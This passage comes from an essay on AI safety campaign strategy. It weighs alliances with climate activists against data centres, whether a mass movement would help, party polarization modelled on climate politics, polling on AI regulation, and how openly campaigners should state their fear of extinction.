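| Pollution controls on the turbines | Cleaner air | A higher cost and perhaps a short delay |
| Recycled water for cooling | A safer supply of drinking water | Almost none |
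| The company pays for new power lines | Lower electricity bills | Almost none for a rich company |
| No data centre on this site | No noise or pollution from it | Moves the building |
| A statewide moratorium | The same protection across the state | Moves new buildings to other states |
| A national moratorium on AI data centres | The same protection across the country | Slows growth in computing power unless companies build abroad |
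| A legal limit on the computing power used to train a model | None directly | Slows frontier AI wherever governments enforce it |

The first three demands could greatly improve life in Memphis, but xAI could meet them all and keep training larger models. The last would not protect air quality, because a company could comply and still run dirty turbines for other work. A national moratorium on new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders has called for, best serves both air quality and AI safety, although companies could still train new models in existing data centres.

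A simple calculation shows how much opponents would have to block. Suppose a company plans to double its computing power every year, and opposition always keeps it a fraction s below its plan. It then reaches each level late by

delay in years = log₂[1 / (1 − s)]

If the company loses a tenth of its planned capacity, the delay is about eight weeks. Opponents would have to block half of that capacity to cause a delay of a year.

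The real delay could be shorter because AI companies also face a shortage of the memory that their chips need, which the IEA expects to last at least until the end of 2027. A company that is waiting for chips loses little time when a town rejects one of its buildings. It can also prioritize its most advanced training, so that a shortage of space slows its ordinary services first.

Opposition could have a larger effect through investors than through the projects it blocks. According to the IEA, technology companies can no longer fund data centres out of their own money, so the growth of data centres depends on lenders' confidence. If hundreds of local disputes convince lenders that projects often fail, they may charge more to finance every project, including those that nobody opposes.

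### Reasons to refuse an alliance

On the climate side, Solnit comes close to rejecting an alliance. She shares the AI safety movement's distrust of AI companies, and her essay opens with Coxon's warning. But she presents her associates' argument for focusing on "the destruction afoot right now" rather than potential dangers, and a climate movement that agreed would have little reason to work on loss of control. Climate groups might also hesitate because Anthropic finances one of the main political networks for AI safety rules.

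AI safety campaigners, for their part, often object on factual grounds. Andy Masley, a writer from the effective altruism movement, in which many of these campaigners started, argues in *The AI water issue is fake* (2025) that data centres use a trivial share of America's fresh water. His argument gives campaigners a reason to stay out of protests where speakers say that AI is using up the country's water, because repeating a false claim could make people less willing to trust their warnings about future AI. They could still work with environmentalists, for example by supporting a town with evidence that its own water is at risk.

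A company could also split the alliance by giving one partner what it wants. If xAI replaced its turbines with solar panels and batteries, many climate activists would reasonably count that as a victory and turn to other polluters. AI safety campaigners would have fewer allies against the same training runs, and a cleaner site might be harder to oppose.

The partners could reduce this risk by choosing demands that serve both from the start. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically so that it can make better forecasts. A law could require each large data centre to report its electricity and water use and the computing power it devotes to training AI. Climate groups could then check companies' claims about emissions, and a regulator could see who was preparing an unusually large training run. Neither partner would have to accept the other's view of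 which danger is greater.

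## Whether a mass movement would help or harm

AI safety campaigners disagree about whether to build a mass movement, which would bring together many people with different reasons for joining. Some think only organised voters can overcome the AI industry's influence. Others, just as worried about catastrophe, think a movement would end up demanding the wrong things and put off politicians who might have helped.

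### The case for a movement

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, argues that a field used to private meetings with officials needs ordinary people on its side. In November, themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, made a similar case to readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The author managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, which spent money against candidates it considered too close to the AI industry. The case for a movement has four premises:

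1. The AI industry can outspend the people who want to limit it.
2. Gains that advocates make through private contacts are easily reversed.
3. Politicians will defy a rich industry if an issue is salient enough to cost them votes.
4. Organised voters can make AI that salient.

If all four are true, anyone who wants lasting limits on AI has good reason to help build a movement.

The industry's critics outspent it in the 2026 elections. By 6 November, its political committees had spent $27.9 million, while committees that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry's power had spent $44.4 million, according to Gage. These totals exclude lobbying and may understate campaign spending. For example, federal records list $3.2 million in spending by the industry's main network on one South Carolina candidate, but press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. The safety side received $40 million from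 Anthropic, and could lose that support if it asks for rules Anthropic dislikes.

themayadecline expects this to happen, because any rule that greatly reduces existential risk will also reduce AI companies' profits. That is plausible for a halt to frontier development. It is less convincing for audits, which a large company may welcome if smaller competitors can't afford them.

Crypto and AI committees also won few races with their money. They spent $250 million between them, and most of what they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). But the threat of spending can silence politicians even when the spending itself fails. Alex Bores sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, and the industry's network promised to spend at least $10 million against him, according to his own account, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10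 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026). *The Flood* (Leicht, 2026) reports that he lost his congressional primary despite $19 million in support, and that party leaders in Congress began encouraging members to take no position on AI. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, wrote this before the industry's defeats in November, which may have made members bolder.

The second premise is true of executive orders, which a new president can cancel with a signature. Laws last longer, and small professional groups have helped pass several. In the interview that Qureshi introduced, Sneha Revanur of Encode accepts that companies were already writing many of the safety plans that California and New York now require, but she thinks the laws matter because they give governments practice in regulating AI.

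In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from passing such laws, but 99 senators voted to remove the proposal from a larger bill. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, credits much of this result to public opposition, voiced by the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. This supports the third premise, that politicians defy the industry when voters are watching. It also shows that the public can protect advocates' gains without a mass movement for AI safety.

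AI too has gained salience without a mass movement. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) reports that its salience was rising faster than any other issue's among American voters, and that caring about AI no longer went with knowing a lot about it. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI in some way, and that whichever constituencies are organised will shape the result. This is a better argument than the fourth premise, because a few small groups would only have to direct some of the public anger towards useful laws, not create it.

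It is unclear whether campaigners have enough time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which quickly changed the public's mind. But as Transformer points out, 20 years passed between the founding of its main committee in 1787 and the ban on the slave trade, and abolishing slavery itself took another three decades. The nuclear freeze campaign took just over two years to fill Central Park with protesters, but it never achieved a freeze.

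### Can anyone steer a movement?

In September 2025 Leicht argued that AI safety is an especially bad subject for a mass movement because its demands need to keep changing. Nobody yet knows which rules will work, but members join for a specific demand and may feel betrayed when leaders drop it. Suppose a movement wins a law covering every model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If better methods cut the number of operations needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, then two years later developers can build an equally dangerous model with about 10²⁴ operations. The law won't apply to that model, but the movement may keep defending the old threshold.

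Campaigners could avoid this by demanding a regulator with the power to change the number. The US Clean Air Act similarly requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. A demand for a regulator is harder to chant than a number, but it would stay useful for longer.

Leicht's own example of a successful movement, the Brexit campaign, also weakens his argument. It united people with very different motives behind a single demand. A ban on superintelligence is a goal of that size, though Leicht says AI safety has none. PauseAI US already recruits this way, welcoming people with any worry about AI if they support its proposed solutions. Leicht's objection is therefore stronger against a movement for detailed rules than against one for a halt. But a movement for a halt would be very hard to redirect if the halt turned out to be a mistake.

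A movement would also find it difficult to tell whether it was making progress. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and check whether fewer people die, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Leicht warns that some apparent victories could make things worse. If a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally, protesters may celebrate even though outsiders can no longer see what those models can do. Compulsory incident reports would give a movement something to count, but a fall in reports could mean companies had become better at hiding incidents.

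Other causes could also take over the movement. Many people would join because they distrust corporations or fear for their jobs, and their leaders might find those subjects easier to campaign on. Even a fairly uniform group like New York's democratic socialists disagrees about why the AI industry is bad, according to Capelouto (2026), in *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists*. Gage describes a faction of "AI populists" who see job loss and deepfakes both as real problems and as a way to recruit people for a fight over wealth and power. These populists might be satisfied with a publicly owned AI laboratory even if it was no better at controlling its models.

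### A case of message drift

In mid-2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, published a nearly 300-page draft bill. According to Leicht, it would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into a stronger federal law and increased funding for the government's centre for testing AI. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could reasonably have supported or opposed that bargain.

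Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading AI safety group in Washington, opposed the bill and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht reports that the advertisements left out what the bill would do for safety and attacked the override, linking it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements gave viewers no information about the danger that had led many of the group's allies to work on AI.

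Leicht liked the draft, so he is not neutral, and the group may have been right that a better deal would come. The advertisements still show how a message can drift. Child safety groups and trade unions had helped defeat earlier attempts to override state laws, and most would never have traded those laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. An AI safety group that wanted to keep them as allies could hardly consider such a trade.

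In 2025 Leicht proposed an alternative to a mass movement. He recommended narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as young people, workers or artists, because other causes could not easily take them over. But narrow groups also have to form coalitions to pass laws, and this coalition of professional organisations drifted even though no mass movement was involved. His later essay recommends more AI safety groups with different allies in both parties. That might have given the bill some defenders, but a company could also praise whichever group asked for the least.

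### Would a movement create its own opposition?

Politicians treat public support as evidence of what other voters think. Leicht fears that once politicians learn that donors have been paying to organise some calls from constituents, they will dismiss even the spontaneous ones. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, social media users accused people warning about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted much of this backlash, but accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk.

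The accusation would probably have come even without a mass movement, since critics had already attacked Encode, the kind of small group Leicht prefers, over its funders. A movement with many small donors and real local branches would be easier to defend than a few groups that depend on wealthy people in the AI industry. Campaigners who recruit in secret, or pay people to pose as spontaneous supporters, would deserve the criticism.

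Violence could do more damage. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives. Neither point shows what a larger AI movement would do. Even a movement that bans violence and expels members who advocate it can't control who reads its warnings.

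A mass movement's leaders can at least choose their words. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement, when recordings surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. Experiments on climate protest suggest that disruptive groups can make moderate ones look better, but this works only if the public can tell them apart, which it can't do when a moderate group's spokesman talks about arson.

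### How the US parties divided over climate change

Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that AI must avoid the partisan division over climate change "at all costs". That division developed over time. In 1988 the Republican George H. W. Bush campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the UN's climate treaty. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that roughly half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans thought so.

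Industry helped widen the gap. Fossil fuel companies and manufacturers formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions, and a 1998 plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute aimed to make the public more aware of uncertainties in climate science. Party leaders also gave voters a reason to take sides. Al Gore, a Democrat, helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and President George W. Bush, a Republican, rejected it in 2001. In a memo a year later, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep stressing scientific uncertainty.

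Democrats may have unintentionally contributed to Republican voters' scepticism about climate change. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula analysed decades of news coverage and found many more messages on climate from Democratic leaders than from Republican ones. They argue that Republican voters were partly reacting to the Democrats. If so, a famous advocate such as Gore can make an issue more prominent while making the other party's voters less receptive.

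Mass protest cannot have caused the original partisan split over climate, because the largest American climate marches and the school strikes came years later. In 2009 and 2010, the main environmental groups relied on negotiations with companies and members of Congress to pass a cap on emissions, and the bill died in the Senate. Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that they lost partly because they had no broad grassroots organisation, while conservative activists made Republican legislators afraid to compromise. But a broad movement might also have deepened the split, since most of its members would probably have been Democrats.

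### How divided opinion on AI is

Republicans and Democrats mostly agree that AI should be safe and regulated, but differ more over how serious its risks are. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, to 66%. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in mid-September whether they put safety or innovation first. The table adds results from AP-NORC and YouGov polls from the same month.

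| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 40% | 36 points |

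Answers in the last row reflect views of Trump as well as of AI. Yet while 77% of Republicans approved of his overall performance, 42% were unsure about his AI policy. Many Republican voters have apparently not yet adopted his position on AI, so campaigners still have some time to reach them.

Voters don't clearly favour either party on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge on the issue, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant edge for Democrats. Politicians who criticise AI include the Republicans Ron DeSantis and Josh Hawley as well as Bernie Sanders, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Voters of both parties agreed on climate change until their leaders made the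 issue a test of loyalty.

China is the subject most likely to divide Americans over slowing AI. Politico's September poll found them split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries, even though most thought AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Worry about falling behind other countries also hurt climate policy. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that set limits for rich countries but none for developing ones such as China. An international treaty on AI would address this worry better than a halt by the United States alone.

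Some campaigners think the fear of partisanship is exaggerated. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, November 2026) argued that a partisan who adopts a popular position looks better, and the position looks no worse. For instance, Trump retreated on tariffs under heavy partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. When Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing social media users agreed with him while insulting him.

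These examples show that partisan attacks can work, but climate change is a counterexample to the general rule. Concern about it was common in both parties before it became a Democratic cause. Tariffs also raise prices that voters notice, whereas the worst harms of AI have not happened. The recommendation to fund groups on both sides is sensible whether or not the rule holds, but it has become harder to follow because most of the Republicans the Anthropic-funded network supported in November lost.

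### Should campaigners say what they fear most?

A broad movement would probably talk more about jobs and data centres than about extinction, which does badly when people compare messages. Yudkowsky and Soares instead say what they most fear. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that he expects everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds an overly powerful AI under present conditions. In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urged others, including people who work on policy, to say what they actually believe about AI. He thinks listeners take a concern less seriously when the speaker seems embarrassed by it.

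In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for briefing politicians, argues that most people have never heard the case for extinction risk, rather than having rejected it. He thinks policy groups keep it from them by worrying too much about respectability. Many parliamentarians have signed ControlAI's statement, which supports his view, but they signed after private briefings, and politicians who will listen for half an hour differ from typical voters.

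Sherman's main concern is extinction too, but he thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", meaning campaigning with people who worry about their children or a local data centre. McCoy calls such worries "symptoms" of the enormous, unaccountable power of a few billionaires. Both men told Transformer this openly, so someone can favour a broad message and still be candid, as long as people can easily find out the campaigners' ultimate goal.

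A campaigner can also be candid without mentioning extinction first, as long as people know the campaign's real aims before they decide to support it. The script that did well in Engagious' focus groups began with jobs and data centres but reached catastrophe before making any request. Members of a coalition can honestly give different reasons, and a union organiser who doesn't expect extinction has no duty to warn of it.

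### The campaigner who talks only about water

A campaigner who fears that AI will cause human extinction and wants to stop companies from training larger models might oppose a company's plan to build a data centre in a dry town. At a public meeting, she might talk only about the water it would take from the local aquifer.

| What she does | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Gives accurate local figures and mentions that she also fears losing control of AI | Fair |
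| Gives the same figures and leaves out extinction, but answers honestly if anyone asks | Usually fair at a single meeting |
| Says that water is the reason she opposes the data centre | Misleading |
| Leads the residents' negotiations without telling them her aim | Misleading, even if every figure is correct |
| Says that AI is using up the nation's water | False, whatever her motives |

The second case is fair because nobody expects a speaker at a planning meeting to list all her beliefs, and the council can check her figures without knowing her motives. She should also care about the water for its own sake. One test is what she would do if the company offered to use only recycled water. Her argument was sincere if she would welcome the offer and then say she still has another objection, but it was a pretext if she would look for a new complaint without admitting why.

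Leading the negotiations is different because the residents now rely on her. They may want a good deal, while she wants no deal. If she persuades them to reject the recycled water and the company builds anyway, they lose something they valued for the sake of a goal they never chose. Kant's principle of publicity, from *Perpetual Peace* (1795), explains why this is wrong. He held that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only by staying secret. She could tell the residents that she fears extinction as well as caring about their water, and keep many of her allies, but her plan to turn down any offer, however good for them, would fail if she announced it.

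If the residents learn of her aim from someone else, they may also stop believing her accurate figures. No study appears to have tested this with AI campaigners, but in a related study, *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan, Sommers and colleagues found that people condemn hypocrites largely for giving a false impression of their own virtue, and are much more forgiving of those who admit their failings. Admitting a second motive early might protect her in the same way, although a second motive is not a moral failing.

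Suppose she would win 300 supporters by hiding her fear and 200 by disclosing it, and that 60% of the 300 would leave if they found out. With a probability p of discovery, hiding it leaves her with an average of

300 × (1 − 0.6p)

supporters. This falls below 200 once p is more than about 56%. The numbers are invented, but a campaigner's chance of discovery is high if she has a public record of posts about extinction or an employer that publishes its aims. Opponents of AI safety groups are already searching for such connections. The sum also leaves out the harm to everyone else, since a council that feels tricked by one campaigner may distrust the next person who brings evidence about an aquifer.

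Campaigners could test whether being open about their fear of extinction from AI would lose them trust or support before they decide against it. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the same accurate text about a data centre's water use, with or without a sentence saying that the speaker also fears extinction. They could then tell half of those who hadn't seen the sentence about her fear, and ask everyone whether they believed the figures and would sign her petition.
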